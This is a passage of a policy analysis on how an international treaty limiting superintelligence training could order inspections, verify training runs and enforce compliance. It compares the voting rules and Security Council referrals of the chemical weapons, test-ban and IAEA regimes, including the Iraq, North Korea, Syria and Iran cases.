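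The INF Treaty also worked best while both sides had something similar to lose. If the United States were far ahead in AI, its threat to resume training would carry more weight than China's. China would then have less power to punish a violation, unless it had other leverage, such as control over materials that chipmakers need.

### Why other states would join

Scher and colleagues expect other states to join once they understand the danger, even though they would have no vote. They suggest offering these states security and access to AI infrastructure. They would also put pressure on states that refuse, which could not own or run chips capable of contributing to superintelligence and might face economic sanctions.

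Many states have accepted an unequal bargain under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which lets five countries keep nuclear weapons and bars everyone else from having them. The coalition agreement is fairer in one respect, because its training limits also apply to the United States and China. A small country that fears superintelligence might reasonably accept having no vote in return for a halt in both countries.

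But Article XII requires more than the Non-Proliferation Treaty does. Sundmark would promise not to retaliate if the United States bombed one of its data centres in a "measured" way, and it would have no vote on whether the evidence was good enough. Sundmark might sign under pressure but still be slow to share intelligence or protect whistleblowers. Giving every party access to the evidence, and a hearing before any penalty except in an emergency, would make the bargain more attractive without giving anyone else a veto.

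### Whether self-help escalates

Scher and colleagues cite several precedents for Protective Actions, including the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges, the 1998 bombing of Iraq and the 2025 strikes on Iran. None of the targets had nuclear weapons. These cases show that powerful states will use force against weaker ones, but they are weak evidence of what would happen if the United States and China sabotaged each other's data centres.

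Supporters would answer that fear of escalation also discourages cheating. The agreement puts large groups of chips in declared facilities, partly to make them easier to disable, and a government that expects to lose its data centre has less reason to start a forbidden run. But a rival looking for an excuse to destroy those chips would also know where they are.

Mistakes are the greater danger. The Straits Times reports the experts' warning that if an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, a government could have only minutes to decide whether it was under attack. A state that sabotaged a data centre might cause similar alarm if the site also served the military, and talks might be too slow to help. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University notes that Chinese officials refused to answer American calls about a suspected spy balloon in February 2023, and thinks Beijing may need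 days or longer to agree on a response. Article XI of the coalition agreement allows 36 hours just to acknowledge a complaint.

The agreement could reduce the risk by treating force differently from other penalties. Any party could stop selling chips to Norland on its own judgement, since it could resume sales if it turned out to be wrong, but it would need the Technical Body to confirm the evidence before using force. The agreement would probably still need an exception for emergencies, and the state planning the strike would decide whether there was an emergency.

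## Who can order an inspection

Inspectors would have to see inside the building before anyone acts against Norland. Whether they get in depends largely on a council's voting rules, because the same governments with the same opinions can lead to an inspection under one treaty but not another.

*Article IX* of the Chemical Weapons Convention lets any party request a challenge inspection of any site in another party's territory. The Director-General picks the team and must notify the suspected state at least 12 hours before the team arrives. The Executive Council can stop the inspection within 12 hours of receiving the request, but only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Stopping it takes the votes of three-quarters of all members, or 31 of 41, and neither the accuser nor the accused can vote. If the Council does nothing, the inspection goes ahead.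 According to one explanation UNIDIR reports, the Council votes rather than seeking consensus because suspected violations need prompt decisions, which a consensus rule could easily block.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has the opposite default. According to the treaty text published by CTBTO (2022), the organisation preparing to run it, an inspection needs at least 30 yes votes in a council of 51, within 96 hours of the request. This means 22 governments can block an inspection just by abstaining. The request must also rest on data from the treaty's monitoring stations or on technical intelligence such as satellite images, so a defector's word would not be enough. Nobody has used these rules, because the treaty is not in force. Nuclear Age Peace Foundation (2025) counted 178 ratifications, but the treaty cannot take effect until several specific states, including the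 United States and China, also ratify it.

IAEA staff can ask for a special inspection without a vote. The standard inspection agreement under the Non-Proliferation Treaty lets them seek access to additional places if the state's information is not enough for the agency to do its job, but the state has to agree. If it refuses, the Director General can go to the Board of Governors, which can call on the state to open the site without delay.

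Of the two AI drafts, If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies' *Article X* requires a majority of the 15-member Council to approve a challenge inspection, while the coalition agreement requires the United States and China to agree. Under both, the host must grant access within 24 hours of the call for an inspection, and no party has to accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year. A case can also reach the Council through the staff's own analysis, without a government complaint. Neither draft sets a deadline for the vote, so the 24 hours start only after the Council has voted.

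### One request under different voting rules

Suppose Sundmark requests an inspection of Norland, and neither country has a seat on the council. 40% of council members are in favour, 40% are against and 20% abstain. Rounding leaves a few extra abstentions in the larger councils.

| Rules | For / against / abstaining | Votes needed | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 16 / 16 / 9 | 31 to stop it | Inspection goes ahead |
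| Test-ban treaty | 20 / 20 / 11 | 30 to approve it | No inspection |
| IAEA special inspection | 14 / 14 / 7 | None to ask; a majority of those voting to back the request | The request stands, without the Board's support |
| Book's AI treaty | 6 / 6 / 3 | 8 to approve it | No inspection |

Even if all nine abstainers under the chemical treaty joined the opponents, they would have 25 votes, six short of the number needed to change the result. Under the test-ban treaty, Sundmark would have to win over ten of the eleven abstainers. It would need two of the three under the book's AI treaty, and only one of the seven on the IAEA's Board.

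Governments can easily avoid offending either side by abstaining, as eleven did in the IAEA's vote on Syria. Norland's diplomats could block an inspection under the test-ban rule just by encouraging governments to abstain, but under the chemical rule they would need 31 governments to vote openly against it.

The test-ban treaty requires Council approval to start an inspection, but not to continue one. The team sends a progress report within 25 days, and its work continues unless 26 Council members, a majority of the full Council, vote within 72 hours to end it. The 20 governments opposed to inspecting Norland could therefore prevent the inspection from starting, but could not stop it once it had begun. Drilling for evidence underground requires a separate vote with at least 26 members in favor.

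The treaty in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is unclear about what majority is needed to order an inspection, as it is for emergency changes. Article X refers to a majority of the Council, which suggests eight votes, but Article III specifies only "a majority", which could mean six if only ten members attend.

### A council of two

The percentages don't work for the coalition agreement's two-member Council, because both members must approve an inspection. If the United States wants to inspect Norland and China is undecided, there is no inspection. If each member independently supported 40% of requests, the Council would approve only 16%.

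The bigger problem is that China and the United States could each block an inspection of their own data centres, because the agreement of Scher and colleagues does not bar a suspected member from voting. The 24-hour deadline would then never start, and in effect only other countries would be subject to challenge inspections. The book's treaty also lets a suspected member vote, but that member has only one vote in fifteen.

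The agreement has other ways to check the two powers. American and Chinese inspectors would have continuing access to declared chips, and both countries would keep spying on each other. The only gap is at undeclared sites, but challenge inspections exist mainly to find out what is inside those.

It would be better to drop the vote and let each power inspect the other a fixed number of times a year, as Washington and Moscow did under their missile treaties. The draft already sets a limit of 20 inspections, close to the 18 that New START allowed. Unlike the INF Treaty's quota, this one should cover any site, declared or not. Keeping the vote but excluding the accuser and the accused, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does, would not help, because if the United States requested an inspection of China, both members would be excluded and nobody would be left to vote.

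Both AI drafts also contain a less obvious veto. The inspected state and the state that requested the inspection must both approve the members of the team. This is harmless if governments approve a list of inspectors in advance, as both drafts seem to intend. But if Norland could reject names after a request arrived, it could delay the inspection indefinitely. Under the chemical convention, the Director-General chooses the team. The accused state can refuse only an observer from the accusing state, and the inspectors' report must record the refusal.

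### The inspection nobody has requested

The Chemical Weapons Convention has the rule most favourable to inspection, but no state is known to have used it since the convention took effect in 1997. In *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, Greengarden (2020) considered a possible request after the 2018 gas attack that killed about 43 people in Douma, Syria, and called it "uncharted territory".

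One explanation is that states have had easier options. According to UNIDIR, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) dealt with many problems through informal clarification and technical assistance visits. The OPCW's Director-General can also open an investigation into serious allegations of chemical weapons use, and a team can deploy in under 24 hours (International Peace Institute, 2017). But a visit by invitation gives the host a lot of control. After the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny was poisoned in 2020, Moscow invited OPCW inspectors. TRT World's *Pressure mounts on Syria, Russia to come clean on chemical weapons* (2021) reports that the visit did not happen because Russia set stricter conditions than other countries had.

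Requesting a challenge inspection amounts to a public accusation, which carries risks for the accuser. It may have to reveal secret intelligence, the inspectors may find nothing, and the accused country may demand an inspection in return. In the first five years of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the United States repeatedly accused Iran of violating it but never requested an inspection, apparently out of caution.

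In other cases an inspection might not have helped much. Britain told the OPCW's Council in October 2026 that Russia had used Novichok nerve agents in Britain in 2018 and against Navalny in 2020, according to the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council*. The most direct evidence of a poisoning is in the victim's blood and at the scene. To request a challenge inspection, Britain would have to name a site in Russia, and a laboratory that makes small amounts of poison is easy to clean or move.

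Finally, the right to inspect may deter cheating without anyone using it. This is hard to test, but Syria is a strong counterexample. Bashar al-Assad's government joined the convention in 2013 and fell in December 2024. During those eleven years, any party could have demanded to see a suspected site, and 31 governments would have had to vote to prevent it. Syria had declared 26 sites linked to chemical weapons, but information given to the OPCW suggests that more than 100 others may have been involved, according to the United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria’s Chemical Weapons* (2026). Homeland Security News Wire's *Chemical Security Is National Security* (2026) reports that inspectors confirmed in May the discovery of dozens of munitions that Assad had hidden from them.

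These explanations are compatible, and because there have been no requests to compare, nobody can say how much each one matters. Fear of the consequences probably applies most directly to AI. Norland's customers might hesitate to accuse it even if the voting rule guaranteed an inspection. An AI treaty could make the accusation less dramatic by requiring a few short-notice inspections every year, with some of the sites chosen at random. It could also let the staff request inspections, so that no single government had to accuse another.

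Inspectors also need money. Homeland Security News Wire reports that in October 2026 the OPCW's new Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, warned that the organization might have to cut core activities because member states, particularly the United States, were late in paying their dues. The coalition agreement would be more vulnerable to late payments, since its regular budget comes entirely from the Council's members. If the United States and China each paid half, a late payment by either could stop half the inspectors from working, without any vote.

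### North Korea's refusal in 1993

The IAEA demanded a special inspection in North Korea, and what followed shows the limits of any authorisation rule. North Korea's inspection agreement took effect in April 1992. The country declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on a single occasion in 1990, but the agency's analysis of samples suggested that it had separated plutonium several times. American satellite images also showed two undeclared sites at the Yongbyon nuclear complex that appeared to hold waste from this work. Testing the waste could have helped show how much plutonium North Korea had made.

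On 9 February 1993, Director General Hans Blix formally asked for a special inspection of the two sites. North Korea refused, claiming they were military sites unrelated to its nuclear programme. The Board saw the satellite images and on 25 February called on North Korea to let the inspectors in, but North Korea refused again.

The IAEA's Director General demanded a special inspection in North Korea without a vote, and the Board supported the demand 16 days later. But the inspection agreement made access depend on the state's consent, and the Board could only call on North Korea to give it. The IAEA had carried out a special inspection in Romania the year before, but a new government had invited it to investigate the previous one's activities.

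A refusal still tells other governments something. Before February 1993, they had to interpret plutonium samples, which few of them could do. Afterwards they knew that North Korea would not open two named buildings. An AI treaty could give a refusal more weight by making it a breach in itself to refuse an authorised inspection. Norland could then no longer avoid a finding of non-compliance just by refusing entry, although the inspectors would still not know what was inside.

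### Managed access

States would be more willing to accept inspections if they could hide what is unrelated to the treaty. Managed access lets them do this. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the inspected state may protect sensitive installations and confidential information unrelated to the convention. If it restricts access, it must make every reasonable effort to agree with the inspectors on another way to establish the facts. The convention's Verification Annex lists some ways to limit what inspectors learn, such as covering equipment, removing papers, logging off computers and restricting chemical tests to checking whether a banned substance is present.

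The test-ban treaty also bars states from using this protection to conceal a violation. Inspectors must start with the least intrusive methods and describe in their report how much access they got. The accused state sees the draft report and has 48 hours to point out information it thinks the staff should not circulate.

AI inspectors could not let Norland log off its computers, because most of the evidence is on them. War on the Rocks compares inspecting a data centre to inspecting a fermenter, which can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. A data centre is easier to find, but the same chips may handle commercial products, intelligence analysis and a prohibited training run. Inspectors who examine network traffic to find the training run could also learn where a country's bottlenecks are and which sites do military work.

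The two most valuable secrets in the building are the model's weights and the training code. Nobody can memorise hundreds of billions of numbers, so a ban on storage devices and outside connections would do much to protect the weights. Code is harder to protect, because an experienced engineer might understand a new training trick in a few minutes and could remember it after leaving. Norland would therefore care most about who reads the code, and might insist that inspectors agree not to work for a rival developer for several years.

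Inspectors can learn a lot without copying either. For a model that uses all its parameters (the individual numbers in its weights) on every token, a token being a fragment of text, a common rule of thumb is

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

Suppose Norland's file of weights takes up 800 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, which makes 400 billion parameters. If the training records show 50 trillion tokens, the total is

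6 × (4 × 10^11) × (5 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP,

the same as the estimate from the power supply. The inspectors would have read a file size and a log, not the model.

Norland might have falsified the log. Developers usually save copies of a model during training, so inspectors could choose two consecutive copies and have Norland's machines repeat the training between them. If the result didn't closely match the second copy, something in the records would be wrong. A program running on site could also compare the weights of the four models that Norland says it trained separately, and report only whether one appeared to be a continuation of another. Neither test would rule out a fifth model that Norland had trained and deleted.

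The coalition agreement protects model weights poorly. For declared runs above 10^22 FLOP, the developer must give the Coalition Technical Body its training code and, on request, saved copies of the model, including the finished one. Since the Technical Body must pass everything it receives to the US and Chinese governments, China could obtain an American company's model by asking the Technical Body to request it. Scher and colleagues probably didn't intend this, since they tell challenge inspectors to pass on only what is relevant to the agreement. The copies could instead stay under seal at the developer's site, where the Technical Body could test them.

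War on the Rocks argues that the inspected state should be able to check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on, rather than rely on a promise to ignore secrets. It also argues that monitoring should separate the evidence of compliance from everything else. It concedes that this is still unproven against a hostile government. Until someone demonstrates it, the United States and China will probably shield more than inspectors would like, and some inspection teams will report that they could not rule out a violation.

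### Choosing a rule for an AI body

The Chemical Weapons Convention's rule fits best for a secretariat that only recommends. An inspection requested by one government would go ahead unless three-quarters of the council objected. The test-ban treaty's rule might appeal to people who want governments in control, but it would let 22 of 51 governments block an inspection by abstaining, and such a secretariat's only power comes from the facts it gathers. Drafters could still borrow the test-ban treaty's penalties for abusive requests, which allow the council to charge the requesting government for the preparations or suspend its right to ask for inspections.

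If technical decisions are to be binding, the Director-General should be able to order an inspection without waiting for a government to complain. This resembles the IAEA's rule, but states would consent when they signed the treaty rather than when inspectors asked. The council could still stop an order within 12 hours by a three-quarters majority, with the accused state not voting. This power would let the Director-General search almost any data centre in the world, so each order should name a site and give reasons, and the yearly limit should apply.

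If enforcement is left to the major powers, each should have its own quota of inspections, because each mainly wants to satisfy itself that the other is complying. Under the coalition agreement's consensus rule, either power could block an inspection the other wants. The United States and China could instead each control ten of the 20 annual inspections and use them without a vote in any party's territory, including each other's. Sundmark would then have to persuade only one of them to inspect Norland.

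## What happened when findings reached the Security Council

If inspectors found a forbidden run in Norland, or Norland refused them entry, the treaty's council could refer the case to the UN Security Council or General Assembly. The General Assembly can only recommend action, but the Security Council can order every UN member, including countries that never joined the AI treaty, to stop trading with Norland.

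Under Article 39 of the United Nations Charter, the Security Council decides whether there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It must find one of these before it can enforce anything, according to the United Nations' *Actions with Respect to Threats to the Peace*, and breaking a treaty does not automatically qualify. The Council can then choose measures short of force under Article 41, such as trade sanctions, or military action under Article 42 if it considers those measures inadequate. Article 25 obliges all UN members to carry out its decisions.

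A decision needs nine of the Council's 15 votes, and under Article 27 any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto it by voting against it. In practice, an abstention does not count as a veto. Permanent members still use the veto often. Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026) lists recent vetoes of resolutions on a ceasefire in Gaza and on ending the war that began with American and Israeli strikes on Iran in February 2026.

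The veto does not apply to procedural votes, so nine members can hold a meeting about Norland even if China objects. Article 27 also requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Council votes on recommending a peaceful settlement. But this requirement does not cover votes on sanctions or force, so a permanent member can veto such measures against itself.

### Iraq, 1991 to 2003

The inspectors in Iraq had about as much legal power as the Council can give. After a US-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait, the Council passed Resolution 687 on 3 April 1991 by 12 votes to one, with two abstentions. It required Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and all missiles with a range above 150 kilometres. A new UN Special Commission, UNSCOM, was responsible for all of these except the nuclear programme, which went to the IAEA. The Council therefore imposed the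 remedy before the inspectors had found most of the violations, and the IAEA's Board did not declare Iraq non-compliant until July.

UNSCOM supervised the destruction of more than 38,000 chemical munitions, 690 tonnes of chemical agent and 48 long-range missiles. Iraq admitted to a biological weapons programme only in 1995, after inspectors had asked what it had done with tonnes of imported material for growing bacteria. In 1996 UNSCOM had Iraq demolish Al Hakam, a factory that had made anthrax and botulinum toxin. Iraq had claimed that the factory produced animal feed.

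The Council's embargo on Iraqi oil was to last until the Council agreed that Iraq had disarmed. This helped the inspectors, because any permanent member could keep the embargo in place by vetoing its end. But in 1997 the US Secretary of State, Madeleine Albright, rejected the view that sanctions should end if Iraq met its obligations on weapons, which gave Iraq much less reason to cooperate. An AI treaty that kept Norland under sanctions until a council voted to lift them would have the same weakness, unless the treaty specified what Norland had to do and let the inspectors certify that Norland had done it.

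UNSCOM relied on governments for intelligence and borrowed most of its experts from them. Iraq accused the inspectors of spying. In early 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used UNSCOM's work to eavesdrop on Iraqi military communications, and American officials confirmed part of the story. By then the inspections had collapsed. Iraq stopped cooperating in October 1998 and agreed to resume in November under threat of bombing. On 15 December, UNSCOM's chairman reported that Iraq had obstructed the inspectors again. The inspectors left the next day, and the United States and Britain began four days of air strikes without a new Council vote.

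No inspectors worked in Iraq under the Council's mandate for nearly four years. In 1999 the Council replaced UNSCOM with a commission whose inspectors were UN employees. In November 2002 it voted 15 to 0 to give Iraq a final opportunity to comply, and Iraq let inspectors back in as American troops gathered nearby. They carried out about 730 inspections in under four months, had Iraq destroy about 70 missiles that exceeded the range limit, and found no stockpiles of banned weapons. On 7 March 2003 the IAEA told the Council that it had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme. The United States and Britain could not win Council support for a resolution authorising force, but they invaded anyway on 20 March.

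American investigators later concluded that Iraq had secretly destroyed its chemical stockpile in 1991. Because Iraq had kept poor records, the inspectors could not confirm the destruction, and governments that distrusted Iraq treated the missing weapons as hidden. An AI developer that deleted the logs of a legal run might put its country in a similar position.

### North Korea and the end of its monitors

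On 1 April 1993, after North Korea had refused a special inspection, the IAEA's Board voted 28 to 2, with four abstentions, to find it non-compliant and refer it to the Security Council. The Council passed Resolution 825, which called on North Korea to honour its inspection agreement and reconsider its announced withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Although the resolution included no penalty, China and Pakistan abstained.

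The United States then negotiated on its own. Under a deal signed in October 1994, North Korea froze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and a promise of two reactors less suited to making weapons. IAEA inspectors monitored the freeze for eight years. The deal collapsed in late 2002, North Korea expelled the inspectors, and in February 2003 the Board referred the country to the Council again. The Council adopted no resolution on the case for more than three years.

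North Korea tested its first nuclear bomb on 9 October 2006. Five days later, the Council unanimously imposed sanctions. The first referral had come thirteen and a half years earlier, and for most of that time the permanent members had disagreed or preferred to negotiate. After further tests, the Council imposed heavier sanctions, including a limit of 500,000 barrels a year on refined oil imports. The sanctions probably slowed the weapons programme but did not stop it.

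The sanctions on North Korea have no expiry date, but the panel of experts that monitored them needed a new mandate every year. On 28 March 2024, Russia vetoed the renewal, although 13 members voted for it and China abstained. According to the United States and its allies, Russia was by then buying North Korean weapons, which the sanctions forbid, for its war in Ukraine. The panel was therefore investigating a country that could veto its renewal. Eleven countries, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, later set up their own monitoring team outside the UN.

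### Syria and the question of who did it

On 21 August 2013, a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, outside Damascus. The United States threatened air strikes, and on 14 September it agreed with Russia on a plan for Syria to give up its chemical weapons. The OPCW's Executive Council adopted the plan on 27 September, and the Security Council unanimously made it binding the same day in Resolution 2118. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and the last of them left the country on 23 June 2014, less than nine months after the resolution.

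This was a success, but it covered only what Syria had declared. Attacks with chlorine and sarin continued. Under Resolution 2118, the Council would impose measures if Syria did not comply, but each measure needed another vote, which Russia could veto.

OPCW inspectors in Syria were at first mandated to establish whether someone had used a chemical weapon, but not who. In August 2015 the Security Council unanimously created a joint UN-OPCW investigation to identify who was responsible. In all, it blamed the Syrian government for four attacks and the Islamic State group for two. In February 2017 Russia and China vetoed sanctions based on its findings up to then. On 24 October, Russia vetoed an extension of the investigation's mandate, two days before the investigators blamed Syria for a sarin attack that had killed more than 80 people in Khan Shaykhun. Russia complained that the investigators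 had not visited the site. It vetoed two more extensions in November, and the investigation ended.

Governments that wanted the investigation to continue then took the task to the OPCW's Conference, where no state has a veto. On 27 June 2018, the Conference voted 82 to 24 to let the OPCW's Technical Secretariat identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. The votes in favour were 77% of those cast, above the two-thirds needed. Russia argued that the Chemical Weapons Convention gave the Secretariat no such role and that the decision intruded on the Security Council's powers.

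The Secretariat's new team issued its first report in April 2020 and blamed the Syrian air force for three attacks in March 2017. The Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the weapons involved, with 29 votes in favour, one more than necessary. Syria did not, and on 21 April 2021 the Conference suspended Syria's right to vote and hold office in the OPCW, by 87 votes to 15 with 34 abstentions.

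Giving the staff responsibility for attribution allowed findings to continue, but the available penalty was small. The United States had already struck a Syrian air base in 2017, and it struck other sites with Britain and France in 2018, both times without the Council's authorisation. The Conference's vote on attribution is the useful precedent for an AI treaty. Who ordered a training run in Norland is a question of fact, and a treaty could give the staff the job of answering such questions before any particular government stands to be embarrassed by the answer.

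### Iran, from exposure to the 2015 deal

In August 2002, an Iranian opposition group revealed two secret nuclear sites. IAEA inspections confirmed years of undeclared work, but the agency's Board postponed a formal finding while Britain, France and Germany negotiated with Iran. The Board found Iran non-compliant on 24 September 2005, by 22 votes to 1 with 12 abstentions, and on 4 February 2006 it voted 27 to 3 to report the case to the Security Council. The Council first demanded that Iran stop enriching uranium and then, on 23 December 2006, unanimously imposed sanctions, with Russia and China voting in favour.

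Iran kept enriching uranium, going from a few hundred centrifuges running in 2006 to about 19,000 installed by late 2013. The UN sanctions mostly restricted nuclear, missile and arms trade. American and European sanctions on Iran's oil and banks did much more damage to its economy from 2012. In July 2015, Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions, in a deal called the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action.

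The Security Council endorsed the Iran nuclear deal in Resolution 2231. The resolution asked the IAEA's Director General to send regular updates to the agency's Board of Governors and, where appropriate, to the Council at the same time (text reproduced by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026). The Director General could therefore report to the Council without a Board vote.

### How snapback reversed the veto

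Resolution 2231 also included a procedure called snapback. A state taking part in the deal could notify the Council that Iran was seriously failing to keep its commitments. The Council then had 30 days to pass a resolution continuing the sanctions relief. If it did not, the old sanctions returned.

Normally, Russia could protect Iran by vetoing new sanctions. Under snapback, the Security Council would vote on a resolution to keep sanctions lifted, and the sanctions would return if it failed. The United States, Britain or France could therefore restore sanctions by vetoing the resolution. Russia could not use its veto to stop them, because that would also defeat the resolution.

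The United States tried to use snapback in August 2020, two years after it had left the deal. Thirteen of the Council's 15 members rejected the attempt, mostly because they thought a state that had left could no longer use it. Britain, France and Germany were still in the deal when they started the procedure on 28 August 2025 (Dawn, 2025). They would soon have lost the power to do so, because the resolution was due to expire on 18 October.

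On 19 September, only Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted to continue Iran's sanctions relief. Nine members voted against and two abstained, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. The draft fell five votes short, so it would have failed even if no member had a veto. A week later, the Council rejected a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month extension by the same margin. The sanctions returned on 27 September, 30 days after the notice.

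Most of the Council believed that the snapback of UN sanctions on Iran was valid, but Russia rejected it. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* quotes Russia's representative as saying, "There has been no snapback and there will be no snapback." Russia accused the three European states of having broken the deal and argued that they had no legal or procedural grounds for triggering snapback. Britain replied that Resolution 2231 required only a notice from a participant who believed Iran was in serious breach. Russia's complaint about European conduct may have been partly fair, but Britain's reading is closer to how the procedure worked, since the resolution did not require a judge to approve the notice first.

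The United Nations' *Security Council Warned Iran Nuclear Stalemate Is Creating Oversight Vacuum* records that the UN Secretariat considers the sanctions back in force. In June 2026 the permanent members were still arguing about whether they were, and the United States complained that two Council members were blocking a routine report from the sanctions committee. A country that agrees with Russia can keep trading as before, so snapback changed the legal requirements more than it changed the behavior of Iran's partners.

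On 9 September 2025, Iran and the IAEA signed an agreement on inspectors' access to all nuclear facilities, including those that Israel and the United States had bombed in June. Once UN sanctions returned, Iran moved to suspend the agreement, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*.

### The 2025 finding and the 2026 referral

On 12 June 2025, the IAEA's Board again found Iran non-compliant, by 19 votes to 3 with 11 abstentions. According to a later Board resolution (IAEA, 2026), the finding rested on Iran's failure since 2019 to cooperate over undeclared nuclear material at several sites. Israel started bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the day after the vote (Murphy, 2026), and the United States soon joined in.

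*Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA* (Alvira, 2026) describes the finding as the apparent start of a serious escalation, after which Iran accused the Director General of partiality. Israel could not have planned such a large attack overnight, so the vote probably did not cause it. But the timing made the inspectors look like part of a military campaign, and other states that expect an attack may now hesitate to show inspectors where their facilities are.

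The strikes also ended most of the verification. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety by the end of June 2025 and has since been unable to check about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Its Director General, Rafael Grossi, has estimated that this could be enough for up to ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. War broke out again on 28 February 2026.

Support on the IAEA Board for action against Iran grew slowly. A November 2025 resolution demanding full cooperation got 19 votes, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, and another in June 2026 got 21, according to Newsday. On 9 September 2026, the Board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. The referral would have failed by one vote under the chemical weapons council's two-thirds rule.

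Associated Press' *U.N. nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the U.N. Security Council* (2026) also reports Iran's reply that other countries bombed its facilities, disrupted the inspections and then used the disruption against it. This reasonably explains a delay at damaged sites, but not why Iran was also keeping inspectors out of most undamaged ones when Grossi addressed the Security Council in October. Iran's president has offered to accept verification as part of a wider diplomatic agreement, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Russia and China joined Iran in a statement that the referral risked politicising a technical matter.

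The analyst Ali Vaez predicted that the IAEA Board's referral of Iran would stall at the Security Council, Gauquelin and Zappei (2026) report in *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council*. Eight days after the Board's vote, Russia and China vetoed a new mandate for the panel of experts on the Iran sanctions, with 11 members in favour and two abstaining (Anadolu, *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session*, 2026). Britain insisted that the sanctions still bind every state but conceded that the panel would no longer operate (Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, *Despite these vetoes of the Panel of Experts’ mandate*).

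Snapback had a design gap because it restored the sanctions on Iran without a vote but still required one to keep the panel that monitored them. According to The National's *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026), the United States responded by proposing an independent, multilateral panel to report on compliance, and it accused Russia of arms transfers to Iran that such experts would investigate.

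The Council at least heard from the inspectors. On 27 October, it voted 11 to 2 to hold a meeting on Iran, which Russia and China could not block because the vote was procedural. Anews' *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access* (2026) reports that Grossi told the Council that Iran was allowing verification only at the Bushehr power plant. On 13 November, the IAEA reported that it could not rule out that Iran had diverted nuclear material, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Six days later, Iran had still not opened the bombed sites (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*).

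### The cases side by side

The table separates Syria's declared stocks from its later attacks, and Iran's three encounters with the Council, because the results were so different.

| Case | Who found the violation | Who decided | What was the result | How long it took |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Iraq | UNSCOM and the IAEA | Security Council; later the United States and Britain alone | Embargo and destruction of weapons, then air strikes and an invasion | Nearly eight years of inspections before the 1998 breakdown |
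| North Korea | IAEA staff, then the Board | Security Council | Sanctions, but no expert panel after April 2024 | 13.5 years from referral to sanctions |
| Syria's declared stocks | Syria declared them and the OPCW checked | United States and Russia, then both councils | Removal of about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals | Nine months from the resolution |
| Syria's attacks | Joint UN-OPCW investigation, then the OPCW Secretariat | OPCW Conference, after vetoes in the Security Council | Loss of voting rights | Nearly five years from the first attribution, in August 2016 |
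| Iran, 2002 to 2015 | IAEA staff, then the Board | Security Council | Sanctions, then a negotiated deal | 15 months from finding to sanctions |
| Iran, snapback | Britain, France and Germany | Nobody had to vote for sanctions | Sanctions that Russia and China do not recognise | 30 days from notice |
| Iran, 2026 referral | IAEA staff, then the Board | Security Council | One meeting, and no new sanctions by late November | 15 months from finding to referral |

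These differences depended more on whether a permanent member wanted to protect the accused than on how good the evidence was. The investigators in Syria named the perpetrators, but the Security Council did not act on their findings. In 2006, the Council sanctioned Iran largely for refusing to stop enriching uranium. All the vetoed drafts on Syria, North Korea and Iran described here had at least the nine votes they needed, so they failed only because of the vetoes.

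### Wasil's reading of the record

In a November 2024 Lawfare article, Wasil uses Iran, Syria and Russia to judge whether the world should want an IAEA for AI. He argues that such a body would supply trusted facts, but that enforcement would depend on the preferences of individual nations, especially the superpowers. The 2026 referral of Iran fits his argument.

Wasil is less reliable on what the institutions did. He writes that the Security Council "recommended" sanctions on Iran, but the Council ordered them, and every UN member had to comply. He credits these sanctions with bringing about the negotiations, though the American and European measures probably mattered more. He also writes that Russia "lost its seat on the OPCW" after the United States accused it of using chemical weapons in Ukraine. Russia remained a member. As Wasil and colleagues correctly state, it lost its seat on the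 Executive Council in an election. The election took place in November 2023, months before the American accusation. Wasil and colleagues add that the OPCW considered the evidence it received insufficiently substantiated.

Wasil also covers only cases in which something went wrong. Grossi told the Security Council that the IAEA had drawn conclusions about nuclear material in 179 states in the previous year. Hardly any of these conclusions ever lead to a crisis. Most of those states probably never wanted a bomb, so the rarity of crises does not prove that inspections deter cheating. But a handful of famous failures is still a poor guide to how well routine verification works.

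Wasil thinks an AI agreement would only have to last until researchers had learned to build advanced systems safely, which might take 10, 30 or 50 years. The nuclear record looks better by this standard. North Korea's plutonium freeze lasted eight years, and nobody has shown that Iran has built a bomb in the 24 years since its nuclear program was exposed.

Delay would be harder to maintain for AI. The amount of uranium needed for a bomb changes slowly, but if the computation needed for a given AI capability keeps falling threefold a year, Norland would need only 1/243 of the computation for the same work after five years. An embargo on new chips would therefore become less effective unless Norland also gave up the 71,000 chips it already had.

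### When the accused holds a veto

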